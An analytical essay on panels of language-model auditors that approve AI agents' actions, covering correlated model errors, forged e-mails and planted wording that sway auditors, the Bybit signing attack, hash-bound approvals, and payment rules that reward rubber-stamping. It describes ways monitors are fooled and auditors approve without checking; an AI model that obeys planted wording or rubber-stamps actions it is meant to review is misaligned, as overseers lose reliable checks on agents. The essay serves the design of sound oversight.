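After the panel votes, the network has to record the result. Some of the computers that keep the ledger may crash or send false results, for instance by reporting to the bank's software that the panel approved the payment and to the company that the panel refused it.

To tolerate f faulty computers when messages can arrive arbitrarily late, a network needs at least 3f + 1. The reasoning goes as follows:

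1. Out of n computers, f may never answer, so the network must be able to decide after hearing from n − f.
2. The silent ones may be honest but slow, so up to f of those that did answer may be liars.
3. Any two groups of n − f computers have at least n − 2f members in common. At least one of these must be honest, or the two groups could confirm different results.
4. This requires n − 2f > f, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1.

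If one of four computers is dishonest, any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest. When there are only three computers, two groups of two may share only the dishonest one, which can confirm approval to one group and refusal to the other.

Huang and colleagues claim that their two-thirds threshold ensures correct outcomes with up to a third of auditors faulty. But the 3f + 1 rule ensures only that the honest computers agree on what to record, not that the auditors' judgement is correct. If every auditor believes the fraudster's e-mail, the honest computers will all record a unanimous approval. When honest participants start with different answers, a standard agreement protocol may bring them all to either one.

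That agreement still helps in an approval vote. In the ten-seat example, the fifth vote may reach some computers just before the deadline and others just after it. Without a common record, some would count a valid approval by four votes to one, while the rest would count too few votes for a quorum.

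## Why auditors built on similar models make the same mistakes

In the independent-vote table, a majority of five auditors approves far fewer harmful requests than one auditor because the five make their mistakes on different requests. Language models, however, often make mistakes on the same requests. If five auditors misread a supplier's e-mail in the same way, the four extra votes the company pays for add no information.

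### Nine judges, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine language models from seven model families add to each other's judgments. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treats the most common label as correct.

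None of these tasks involved approving an agent's actions, so the results show how similarly the models err, but not how often a panel would approve a bad payment.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nine models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
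| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, people (estimate) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The panel's lead of 0.2 points on MNLI could be due to chance, and on the other two collections the panel did worse than its best member. It did beat its members' average accuracy, which was about 67.5% on MNLI. That has some value, because a company can find the best model only by testing on cases with known answers, and the best model changes with the task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

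Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be among independent voters. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about one in 5,000. On roughly 22 more items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong answer, and in a yes-or-no vote those would have been unanimous errors too.

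Hard questions explain only a little of this. When Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall from 94%, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes.

Smarter ways to combine the votes barely helped. On MNLI, weighting the models by accuracy gave 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each model's typical errors from the votes alone, gave 70.7%. Such methods closed at most 11% of the gap across these three collections and a fourth test, in which models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Another method, which weights models by how their errors correlate, closed 21% on one test but lowered accuracy on another.

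The human figures come from a simulation in which Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the 100, as if all annotators were interchangeable. This can't capture habits shared by particular people, such as two accountants trained at the same firm, so a real human panel might do worse.

### What an effective vote is

Effective votes are the number of independent votes whose average would be as steady as the panel's. Suppose each auditor's error has variance v and the errors of any two auditors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together. The average error of k auditors then has variance

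(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent auditors it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the result is:

| Auditors | Calculation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391) | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) | 2.18 |
| 21 | 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.391) | 2.38 |

At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size has fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.56, effective votes. Expanding the panel from five auditors to 21 adds only 0.43 of an effective vote and more than quadruples the cost. Halving the correlation would help much more, giving nine auditors about 3.5 effective votes.

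Kohli's panel included models that are now fairly old, such as GPT-4o, but newer models have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three collections, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. By the same formula, the 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Two other measures, which compare the models' answers with the full spread of human answers, ranged from 2.3 to 6.5. The first measure, based on right and wrong answers, seems the closest match for a vote to approve or refuse an action.

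### Where the shared mistakes come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. That figure doesn't carry over directly to a yes-or-no vote, where two auditors who are both wrong always agree. But the study also found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture, and that more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. A network that picks the five most accurate models as auditors may therefore be picking models that make similar mistakes.

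*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models make the same mistakes because they are trained on much the same internet text, fine-tuned on human feedback in similar ways, and built with similar architectures. In its test on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the problem, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

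### A shared blind spot in the approval vote

The effect on an approval vote is easy to work out in a simple model. As before, each auditor approves 20% of harmful requests. Now suppose half of those mistakes fall on requests that fool every auditor at once. This shared blind spot covers 10% of harmful requests. On the other 90%, the auditors err independently, each with probability x, where

0.1 + 0.9x = 0.2, so x = 1/9

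A majority of five wrongly approves one of these other requests 1.15% of the time. In total, the panel lets through

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115 ≈ 11%

Requiring unanimity only lowers this to 10%, because every auditor approves the requests in the blind spot. Twenty-one auditors would also let through 10%.

"Half" implies a correlation of 0.44 between two auditors' errors. Kohli measured similar correlations, 0.39 on MNLI and 0.44 on the chatbot answers.

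The same correlation can arise without a sharp blind spot. Some harmful requests might fool most auditors, others a few, and many almost none. In the last column of this table, the chance that an auditor approves a harmful request varies by request, and it is p or less for a share p^(1/4) of them. The average chance is still 20% and the correlation is still 0.44.

| Approvals needed | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Graded difficulty |
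|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.8% |

So the correlation alone doesn't determine how good a panel is. With graded difficulty, a majority vote is hardly better than a single auditor, but a stricter threshold helps a lot. With a blind spot, a stricter threshold is mostly wasted. Moving from three approvals to four would cost about $37,000 in wrong refusals per harmful action prevented, compared with $7,100 when errors are independent. (This assumes that wrong refusals stay independent.)

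Shared errors make retries less dangerous. If an agent asks five new panels, a harmful request gets through a majority vote about 15% of the time in the blind-spot model, compared with 26% for independent panels. If the first panel recognized a request as harmful, later panels probably will too.

An operator can find out which pattern applies by giving the auditors harmful test requests and counting how many approve each one. Kohli's estimates settled after 200 to 300 items. The test requests should be harmful because auditors that share few errors on ordinary payments could still miss the same frauds.

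### When the dissenting auditor is right

Sometimes one auditor notices the problem but the others outvote it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave a panel of three language models 150 claims from a dataset, all labeled as having mixed evidence. The instructions told the models to answer "conflicting" when the evidence was mixed, but the panel still declared 28 of the claims supported or refuted.

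Complete votes exist for 27 of those 28 errors. In 14 cases, all three models made the same mistake. In the other 13, one model declined to pick a side and was outvoted two to one. In the invoice case, two auditors could likewise trust the e-mail about the new account and outvote a third who points out that the supplier file contradicts it.

Xu also tried a rule under which a single "conflicting" vote decides the outcome. Errors on the mixed claims fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%.

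The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong. It averaged 0.90 for the mistaken verdicts and 0.93 for correct ones on one-sided claims. But when Xu ran a separate test asking GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in a fresh session, whether the evidence pointed both ways, they said yes for about two thirds of the mixed claims on which they had earlier picked a side. An approval ballot could therefore ask auditors for both a vote and the evidence against the action. This would only partly fix the problem, because when Xu had four models list the evidence on both sides first, one didn't improve and many errors remained.

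### Panels that beat their best member

Some panels clearly do better than any of their members. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), language models check written reasoning, the task TRUST started with. Two juries of open models scored 80.8 and 80.2 out of 100 on balanced F1, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, while their best members scored 65.4 and 69.4. A jury of five leading commercial models scored 84.4, but GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9. Without GPT-5.4, the other four scored 81.7 as a jury, 8 points above the best of them.

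A dominant member leaves little for the others to add, but that can't explain Kohli's MNLI result, where all nine models were between 64% and 72% accurate and combining them still gained almost nothing. The juries' errors may have been less similar, or the jurors may have benefited from discussing their judgments before the final verdict.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models identified correct answers better than a single model did on all seven reasoning benchmarks, and attributes this to the models' errors being less correlated. The panel in that paper chooses among many candidate answers, so wrong votes can be split between several of them. In an approval vote on a harmful request, every wrong vote is for "approve".

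*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) is probably the closest test to an approval gate. Committees of one to six open models decided whether to accept 492 database queries written by other models or by a member of the committee, and a query passed only if every member approved. Running the queries on ten test databases had shown which were correct. Each committee's score was the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones it accepted. The best single model scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did slightly better. Committees of four and five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Scores depended heavily on which models were combined, and committees with weaker models tended to do worse.

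### Which remedies help?

The evidence that using different model families helps is mixed. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from competing companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.93. It seems better to choose auditors by how much their measured errors differ. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with weaker but less redundant ones, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

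Even this would be difficult in an open network, because choosing auditors at random doesn't guarantee a mix of language models. If 60% of the auditors run the same model, 68% of five-seat panels will have a majority that runs it.

There is a better case for keeping auditors out of the agent's own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models compare pairs of answers. Each family favoured answers from its own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If the same preference affects approvals, an auditor that shares the agent's model would accept the agent's justification too easily.

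Rewording the question doesn't make auditors more independent. Kohli tried different prompts, reversed the order of the options and added randomness, and the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving auditors different information might work better, for example if one gets the payment history and another gets a record of a phone call to the supplier. None of these studies tested that, and an auditor who sees only part of the evidence may judge less accurately. Dividing the evidence also wouldn't help if the documents were false.

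Programs are more promising because they fail for different reasons. For example, a program that compares two account numbers can't misread the tone of an e-mail. Suppose a program can veto an action and catches half of all harmful requests, including half of those in the shared blind spot. A majority of five then lets through 5.5% instead of 11%, a bigger improvement than unanimity achieves. *AgentTrust* also found far fewer false approvals when it combined rules with a language model. But a tool that is itself a language model may bring the same errors back. Xu's evidence checker relied on a model that was already on the panel, and as a veto it did no better than counting any "conflicting" vote.

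If Kohli's estimate is right, people seem to share fewer errors with each other than models do. That helps only if they are accurate enough, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands. People can, however, call the supplier to check, which the models can't do.

Since human reviewers are expensive, they could review only the requests on which the panel disagrees. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% when at least one model disagreed. About 250 of its 280 errors were on items where the models disagreed. If people had judged all the disputed items correctly, the error rate would have fallen from 28% to about 3%, but they would have had to review 68% of the items.

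An approval panel would need a narrower trigger for escalation. At the earlier error rates, escalating after one refusal would send 41% of legitimate requests to a person, while waiting for two would send 8%. Waiting for the second refusal would raise the share of harmful requests that avoid escalation from 10.0% to 10.1% in the blind-spot model, and from 4.8% to 10.4% with graded difficulty. A sensible compromise is to escalate after two refusals, or after one that cites something a person can check, such as the mismatch between the new account and the supplier file. A person should also review a few randomly chosen unanimous approvals, because disagreement can't reveal mistakes that every auditor makes.

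## When auditors see false information or the approved action is changed

Honest, careful auditors can approve a harmful action if the information they see is false. The software can also run a different action from the harmless one they approved. A stricter approval threshold does little to prevent either problem.

### One forged e-mail, five approvals

If the agent accepts a fraudster's e-mailed claim that the supplier changed banks, it will state the change as fact in its justification for the payment. An auditor then reads the claim in both the e-mail and the justification, and may mistake it for two pieces of evidence.

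Suppose the forgery is good enough that each auditor who relies on it approves with a probability of 90%, instead of the 20% assumed earlier for harmful requests. Even if the auditors judge independently, most panels will approve:

| Approvals needed | Ordinary harmful request | Request with a convincing forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

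A majority of nine auditors would approve the forged request 99.9% of the time, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong. Similar models share errors because they are alike, but even five people with nothing else in common can make this mistake if they read the same document.

Wording inside a request can also sway a language model's verdict without changing any fact about the payment, because the model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text. An honest model manipulated this way votes as an adversary would. Huang and colleagues mention such attacks as a danger for centralized auditors, but their calculations assume no adversaries among language models.

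Drawing auditors at random doesn't help against planted wording, because it reaches every auditor on any panel. Random selection does help against adversaries who are auditors themselves. If they hold 10% of the seats in a large network, they fill four or more seats on a panel of five only about once in 2,200 panels. A good reviewer can resist much of the planted wording. OpenAI's Auto-review wrongly approved only 0.7% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions, though a persistent attacker may succeed more often than the attacks in a fixed test set.

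### The Bybit theft

The best-documented case of approvers seeing one action and authorizing another involved people rather than AI. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The money was in a cold wallet, which keeps cryptocurrency offline, and at least three authorized people had to sign each transfer. They used Safe{Wallet}, a web application that shows a proposed transfer and collects the signatures. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack in detail. In outline, it went like this:

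1. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and used it to add malicious code to the web application.
2. The application kept working normally, except when Bybit's signers were about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet.
3. Bybit's staff started a routine transfer to a more accessible wallet. The web page showed that transfer, but the application sent a different transaction to be signed.
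4. After a signature, the application restored the original details, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. Once there were enough signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. It gave them control of the wallet, which they emptied.

Part of step 4 is inferred, because Safe's stored signatures for Bybit are no longer accessible. Rivas and colleagues worked out from the malicious code what the page must have shown. A Chainalysis investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* also says that the page displayed a legitimate transaction. Sikder's (2025) *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that Sygnia, a security firm, traced the malicious code to Safe's online storage and found that it disappeared two minutes after the theft. According to DL News, a second firm, Verichains,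 independently reached the same conclusions.

The signatures were genuine and matched the transaction that ran, so the wallet's own contract worked as intended. The failure was that the page the signers read did not match what they signed. Requiring more signatures would probably have changed little, since the additional signers would have read the same false page.

The signers could also check the transaction on the small hardware devices that held their keys. Blockworks reports that the last signer, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou, admitted he hadn't fully done so. But checking would have been hard, because Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and altered transactions looked similar on such devices and that part of the content was not human-readable. The clearest warning was one changed field, the operation type, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same type as the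 altered one in January.

A program could have checked that field easily. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares transactions with fixed policies, and a simpler wallet that can only make transfers. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends verifying each transaction with a separate script on a separate, secure computer. It also proposes a time lock, which delays a transfer so that staff can react. A company using the invoice agent could hold every first payment to a new account for 24 hours. Some legitimate payments would then arrive a day late, and the delay helps only if someone checks the payment in the meantime.

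In an approval network, the software auditors use to read requests is the equivalent of Safe's web page. The TRUST white paper recommends a web front end connected to a cryptocurrency wallet, but doesn't specify whether auditors would vote through it. If all of them did, an attacker who altered that page could deceive every panel. Auditors could instead use programs that come from different developers and read the action directly.

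Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that $40 million, less than 3% of the stolen funds, was recovered or frozen. Bybit (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had sued North Korea and obtained a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets.

### Evidence the agent can't rewrite

The simplest defence against false documents is for auditors to get each fact from the system that holds it. In the invoice case, the auditors' software would fetch the invoice from the accounting system and the account number from the supplier file, and ignore the agent's copies. This only works if the company gives outside auditors access to those systems, which many companies will refuse to do.

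Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes an arrangement in which the agent carries the evidence but can't alter it. An independent service checks each fact and signs the result with its own cryptographic key. Such a signed result is called an attestation. Applied to the supplier payment, the process would have these steps:

1. The agent declares that it wants to make the payment. A central hub issues a random identifier for this intent and lists the attestations it needs.
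2. The agent contacts the services. The accounting system attests that the invoice is approved and unpaid, and the bank attests that the account belongs to the supplier. Each signed message includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that the signatures are valid, that the identifiers match, that nothing has expired and that no attestation is missing.
4. A fixed rule decides on the basis of the attested facts. If it doesn't permit the action, the hub refuses.
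5. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later change.

The hub rejects an incomplete set, so the agent can't drop an unfavourable result. It also can't reuse an attestation from another request. But a signature shows only which service issued a statement, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a compromised service or a stolen key defeats the check. Using two services also adds little protection if both copy the same record. If the accounting system takes its account numbers from the supplier file, one wrong entry in that file produces two matching but wrong attestations.

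The scheme uses a fixed rule instead of a vote. The rule can check whether an account belongs to a supplier, but Salfeld-Nebgen notes that it can't check whether the declared intent matches what the user wanted. An approval panel could judge that question and leave the facts to the attesting services. Auditors would then read the bank's confirmation of the account instead of an e-mail making the same claim.

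Each required service adds delay and another possible point of failure. If every payment needs attestations from three services, each independently available 99% of the time, about 3% of payments will have to wait. That seems acceptable for a $48,000 payment but excessive for a $5 subscription.

Attestations can also expire before a slow panel finishes voting. The white paper allows up to 24 hours for an audit that involves people, so an attestation valid for five minutes could expire long before the vote ended. The network would then have to collect the facts once for the auditors and again just before the payment runs. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends such a second check for facts that can change abruptly.

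### What an auditor misses when it sees less

Another way to keep misleading text from auditors is to show them only the user's goal and the action in structured form, for example "pay this month's approved invoices" next to an amount, an account number and an invoice number. The auditors then don't see the agent's justification or the fraudster's e-mail. Google's User Alignment Critic in Chrome works in a similar way.

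This works best for payments and deletions, where a few fields describe the whole action, although even a payment has a free-text reference field. To review an outgoing e-mail or a piece of code, the auditor has to read the text itself.

The auditor also loses useful context, such as the user's later message to "hold the payment to this supplier" or the fact that the supplier combined two invoices into one. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the reviewer did better without the agent's explanations and tool output, but it also did better with more facts about its surroundings. Filtering text by who wrote it therefore seems more sensible than showing less of it.

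A panel could also spread the risk by showing its auditors different amounts of information. Suppose two auditors see everything, three see only the goal and the action, and four of the five must approve. If planted wording persuades both full-view auditors to approve a harmful request, at least two of the other three must also approve it by mistake. If those three, because they see less, each independently approve 30% of harmful requests and refuse 20% of legitimate ones, the harmful request passes about 22% of the time. It would always pass if all five auditors had the full view and were persuaded by the wording.

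The mixed panel also wrongly refuses more legitimate requests. If each full-view auditor refuses 10% of them, as before, the mixed panel refuses 18%, compared with 8% for a panel of five full-view auditors. These auditor error rates are assumed, and a test would be needed to measure how much accuracy auditors actually lose.

### Approving one exact action, once

Correct information doesn't help if the agent can obtain approval for a $4,800 payment and then send $48,000. The approval has to apply to one exact action. A standard way to achieve this uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from data and that changes if any character of the data changes:

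1. The software between the agent and the tool writes down the complete call, including the amount, currency, recipient's account and invoice number. It adds an expiry time and a number that it never uses again.
2. Each auditor's program displays this record and computes its hash. The auditor signs the hash together with the vote.
3. Before the payment runs, the software computes the hash of the call it is about to execute. It compares this with the signed hash and checks the auditors' signatures and the expiry time.
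4. It marks the number as used in the same step in which it releases the payment.

If the agent changes the amount by a cent after approval, the payment's hash no longer matches the approved one and the payment stops. Each approval also works only once, so the agent can't use it to pay the same $4,800 invoice ten times. In Bybit's case, the signatures already matched the exact transaction, so this check would not have stopped it. The method protects only to the extent that the display in step 2 shows auditors the real transaction.

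The hash covers the text of the call, but not everything the call refers to. If auditors approve running `cleanup.sh`, the agent could rewrite the script afterwards without changing its name, so the record must also include a hash of the script's contents. A deletion has the same problem, since files may be added to the folder after the vote.

If an action must exactly match what the auditors approved, even a harmless change, such as a $2 correction to the supplier's invoice, requires a new vote. Single-use approvals also make technical failures harder to handle. When the connection to the bank drops during a transfer, the software may be unable to determine whether the money left. Trying again may pay the supplier twice, but not trying again may leave the supplier unpaid. The bank has to recognize the request number so that a repeated request can't cause a second payment.

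Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme comes close to such a binding but doesn't state it explicitly. In its example of an AI system that prescribes medicine, the signed message contains the identifier, an expiry time and the result of the drug interaction check, but neither the drug nor the dose. The hub would have to store those details with the identifier and compare them before it acts. The paper also doesn't explicitly limit each identifier to one use.

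Huang and colleagues include a related check for groups of agents. It tests whether names and numbers stay the same when one agent passes a message to another, and flags anything that scores below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold would be far too lenient for payments. If the score were the share of fields that arrived intact, a payment with one wrong field out of five would still pass.

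### The sample contract

The white paper's sample contract for agents, which accepts a sensitive action once the caller lists two approvers, contains almost none of these protections.

| Question | Sample contract as printed | What a working contract would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the approvers agree? | counts addresses | a valid signature from each approver |
| Are they different auditors? | no check shown | rejection of repeated addresses |
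| Did the network choose them? | no check shown | comparison with the panel drawn for this request |
| What did they approve? | a type of action and an estimated cost | the hash of the exact call |
| How long is the approval valid, and how often? | no limit shown | an expiry time and a number for single use |

An agent could therefore meet the requirement by listing any two addresses. The error message for a shorter list mentions "multi-sig", short for multiple signatures, but the function receives no signatures to check.

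Huang and colleagues offer the contract only as an example of a policy, so a finished system might not have the same gaps. Their interface for auditing reasoning is much closer to what an approval needs. It has separate functions for assigning auditors, submitting sealed votes and opening them, and it links each session to a hash of the material under review. A developer could adapt it for agent actions by adding the expiry time and single-use limit. A developer who copied the sample contract instead would have less protection than Bybit, whose wallet verified its signers' signatures.

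### Harm spread over several steps

For audits of reasoning, TRUST protects a company's secrets by splitting the material into steps and encrypting each with its own key. An auditor receives the keys only for the assigned step and the steps directly before it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may miss errors spanning several segments when each segment looks valid by itself. They write that tracking dependencies helps but doesn't remove the trade-off.

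If the network split agent tasks in the same way, the supplier fraud could pass as four ordinary steps:

| Step | What its auditor sees | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the e-mail about the new account | step 1 | routine correspondence |
| 2. Change the supplier file | steps 1 and 2 | an office update, with no payment in sight |
| 3. Look up the supplier's account | steps 2 and 3 | a correct lookup |
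| 4. Pay the invoice | steps 3 and 4 | the account matches the file |

The auditor of step 4 never learns that the account number came from an unconfirmed e-mail. The auditor of step 2 could object, but doesn't know that a later step will send money.

The problem grows with the length of the task. A chain of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps, but an auditor sees both steps of a pair only if they are neighbours. Only n − 1 pairs are, which is 2/n of the total, or 20% for ten steps and 10% for twenty. Related steps are often neighbours, so the share of harmful combinations that an auditor could see is probably higher. But an agent that wants to hide a connection can put other steps in between.

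Huang and colleagues ask for "full context" in an action request, which avoids this problem but loses the privacy that splitting provides. They also audit the complete record after a task ends. This audit may reveal the pattern, but only after the payment has been made.

A company could keep more information private by running a program on its own servers that follows the whole task and sends the auditors only selected facts, such as "this account number changed yesterday" or "the agent has already paid this supplier $43,200 this month". The auditors would see the connection without reading the e-mails behind it. But they would have to trust the company's program, which can report only patterns that someone thought to look for.

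Huang and colleagues name zero-knowledge proofs as a possible future solution. These let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. For example, a proof could show that a payment doesn't exceed its invoice while hiding both amounts. These proofs suit exact conditions like this one, but an auditor still needs to read something about the task to judge whether a payment serves the user's goal.

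## How rewards can lead auditors to approve without checking

Accurate information helps only if auditors read it. Rubber-stamping, or approving without checking, saves them that effort, and under TRUST's payment rule it can also earn them more than honest work.

### TRUST's payment rule

Huang and colleagues pay an auditor a reward R for each vote that agrees with the consensus. A vote against the consensus earns nothing and may also cost the auditor a penalty P. The chance of the penalty depends on the auditor's reputation r, a score from 0 to 1:

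chance of penalty = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × (1 − r)

An auditor's reputation also depends on agreeing with the consensus. After each vote, the new score is 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the auditor agreed. The white paper calculates these payoffs for people who audit reasoning and gives no separate ones for action requests.

In its example, R is 6, P is 8, the chance of a penalty ranges from 20% to 50%, and an honest auditor errs 30% of the time. The expected gain per vote is

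0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

Huang and colleagues describe this as the gain of an auditor with a high reputation, but 50% is the penalty rate for a reputation of zero. An auditor with a perfect reputation would gain 3.72. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the work. An auditor who spends ten minutes checking a payment has to cover that time out of the 3.0, while one who approves it unread has almost no costs.

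### What the profit guarantee leaves out

The economic part of the white paper's central theorem compares this honest auditor with a malicious one who always votes wrongly and loses 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 per vote. Over 24 hours and 1,440 votes, the honest auditor's chance of ending without a profit is below 10⁻⁸⁸, and the malicious auditor's chance of breaking even is below 10⁻²⁷. The theorem requires a penalty chance of at least 33% for every auditor, so Huang and colleagues raise the minimum from 20% to 35% for this calculation.

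A rate of 1,440 votes in 24 hours is one vote a minute. According to another part of the white paper, a human check takes minutes to hours, so a person voting at this rate would probably not be checking much.

The malicious auditor in the theorem is also unlikely, because an auditor would have to know the right answer every time to always vote wrong. The theorem doesn't cover an auditor who votes honestly except on one chosen payment, or one who approves everything to save time.

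### When approving everything pays more

With a 50% chance of a penalty, an auditor who disagrees with the consensus in a share d of votes earns on average

6 × (1 − d) − 4 × d = 6 − 10d

Pay therefore depends only on how often an auditor disagrees with the consensus. If the consensus is always right, an honest auditor disagrees with it whenever they make a mistake, while an auditor who approves everything without checking disagrees whenever a request is harmful. Approving everything pays more if harmful requests are rarer than the honest auditor's mistakes.

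| Share of harmful requests | Approves everything | Checks, 30% errors | Checks, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.99 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The last column applies the same payoffs to an auditor with the 5% error rate that the white paper assumes for language models. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, even this auditor would earn more by approving requests without checking them.

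In practice, panels make mistakes. Suppose the other four auditors are honest, each errs 30% of the time, the majority decides and 5% of requests are harmful. A fifth auditor who approves everything agrees with the result 89% of the time and earns about 4.9 per vote, while an honest one agrees 75% of the time and earns about 3.5. The gap is smaller than with a panel that is always right, but the two strategies still break even only when 30% of requests are harmful. If most of the panel approves everything, doing the same earns the full 6 each time, and an honest auditor can lose money by correctly rejecting a harmful request.

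The break-even point changes if auditors are better at recognizing one kind of request than the other. For an auditor who approves a share a of harmful requests and refuses a share r of legitimate ones, honest work pays more once the share of harmful requests exceeds

r / (1 − a + r)

With the rates from the earlier examples, a = 20% and r = 10%, that is about 11%.

Reputation and stake make the problem worse. If 5% of requests are harmful and the consensus is always right, a rubber-stamper's reputation averages 0.95 and an honest auditor's only 0.70, so the honest auditor is more likely to be penalized for each disagreement. Over the 1,440 votes in the white paper's example, the rubber-stamper earns about 7,900 and the honest auditor about 4,300. Auditors who add these earnings to their stake will sit on more panels and have more weight on each.

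Sealed votes don't prevent rubber-stamping, because an auditor can approve without seeing how others voted. Huang and colleagues label lazy reviewers "negligent", but the label applies only to reviewers inside a team of agents under audit, and only if they approved work that turned out to be invalid.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) traces the term to Luu and colleagues, who studied miners, the computers that competed to add new blocks of transactions to the chain. A miner that first checked the previous block lost time it could have spent competing to add the next one.

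Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, describe the general problem in three steps:

1. If the checks work, nobody who acts rationally cheats.
2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a verifier does best to report success without checking.
3. If all verifiers do this, the checks no longer work.

One proof shows that if a verifier can report only success or failure, honest work always passes and checking has a cost, then no payment rule can make it stable for everyone to be honest, where "stable" means that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This is because when all the work is honest, a verifier who reports success without checking is always right and saves the cost of checking.

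Auditors on an approval panel have a similar incentive to approve without checking, although this theorem doesn't fit exactly because agents' mistakes and attempted fraud will always produce some harmful requests. The incentive grows as agents improve, because auditors then find fewer problems for the same effort.

Paying auditors a prize for each problem they find doesn't easily stop them from approving without checking. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) gives an example in which the prize is 50 times the pay for a check. If the checker believes the chance of finding an error is one in 5,000, the expected prize is only 1% of that pay.

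Verifiers may also do only part of the checking. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a paper on checking the training of AI models, reports experiments in which verifiers could still gain by checking fewer stages than required if a substantial share of the work was dishonest. Similarly, an auditor of payments might compare the amount with the invoice, which takes seconds, but skip the phone call about the new account.

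### How many test requests would it take?

A network can make harmful requests more common by planting test requests that look real but have a known correct answer and are never executed. In the white paper's example, 30% of all requests would have to be harmful for honest work to pay as well as rubber-stamping. Reaching that share takes about 36 tests for every 100 real requests if 5% of real requests are harmful, and about 43 if only one in 1,000 is.

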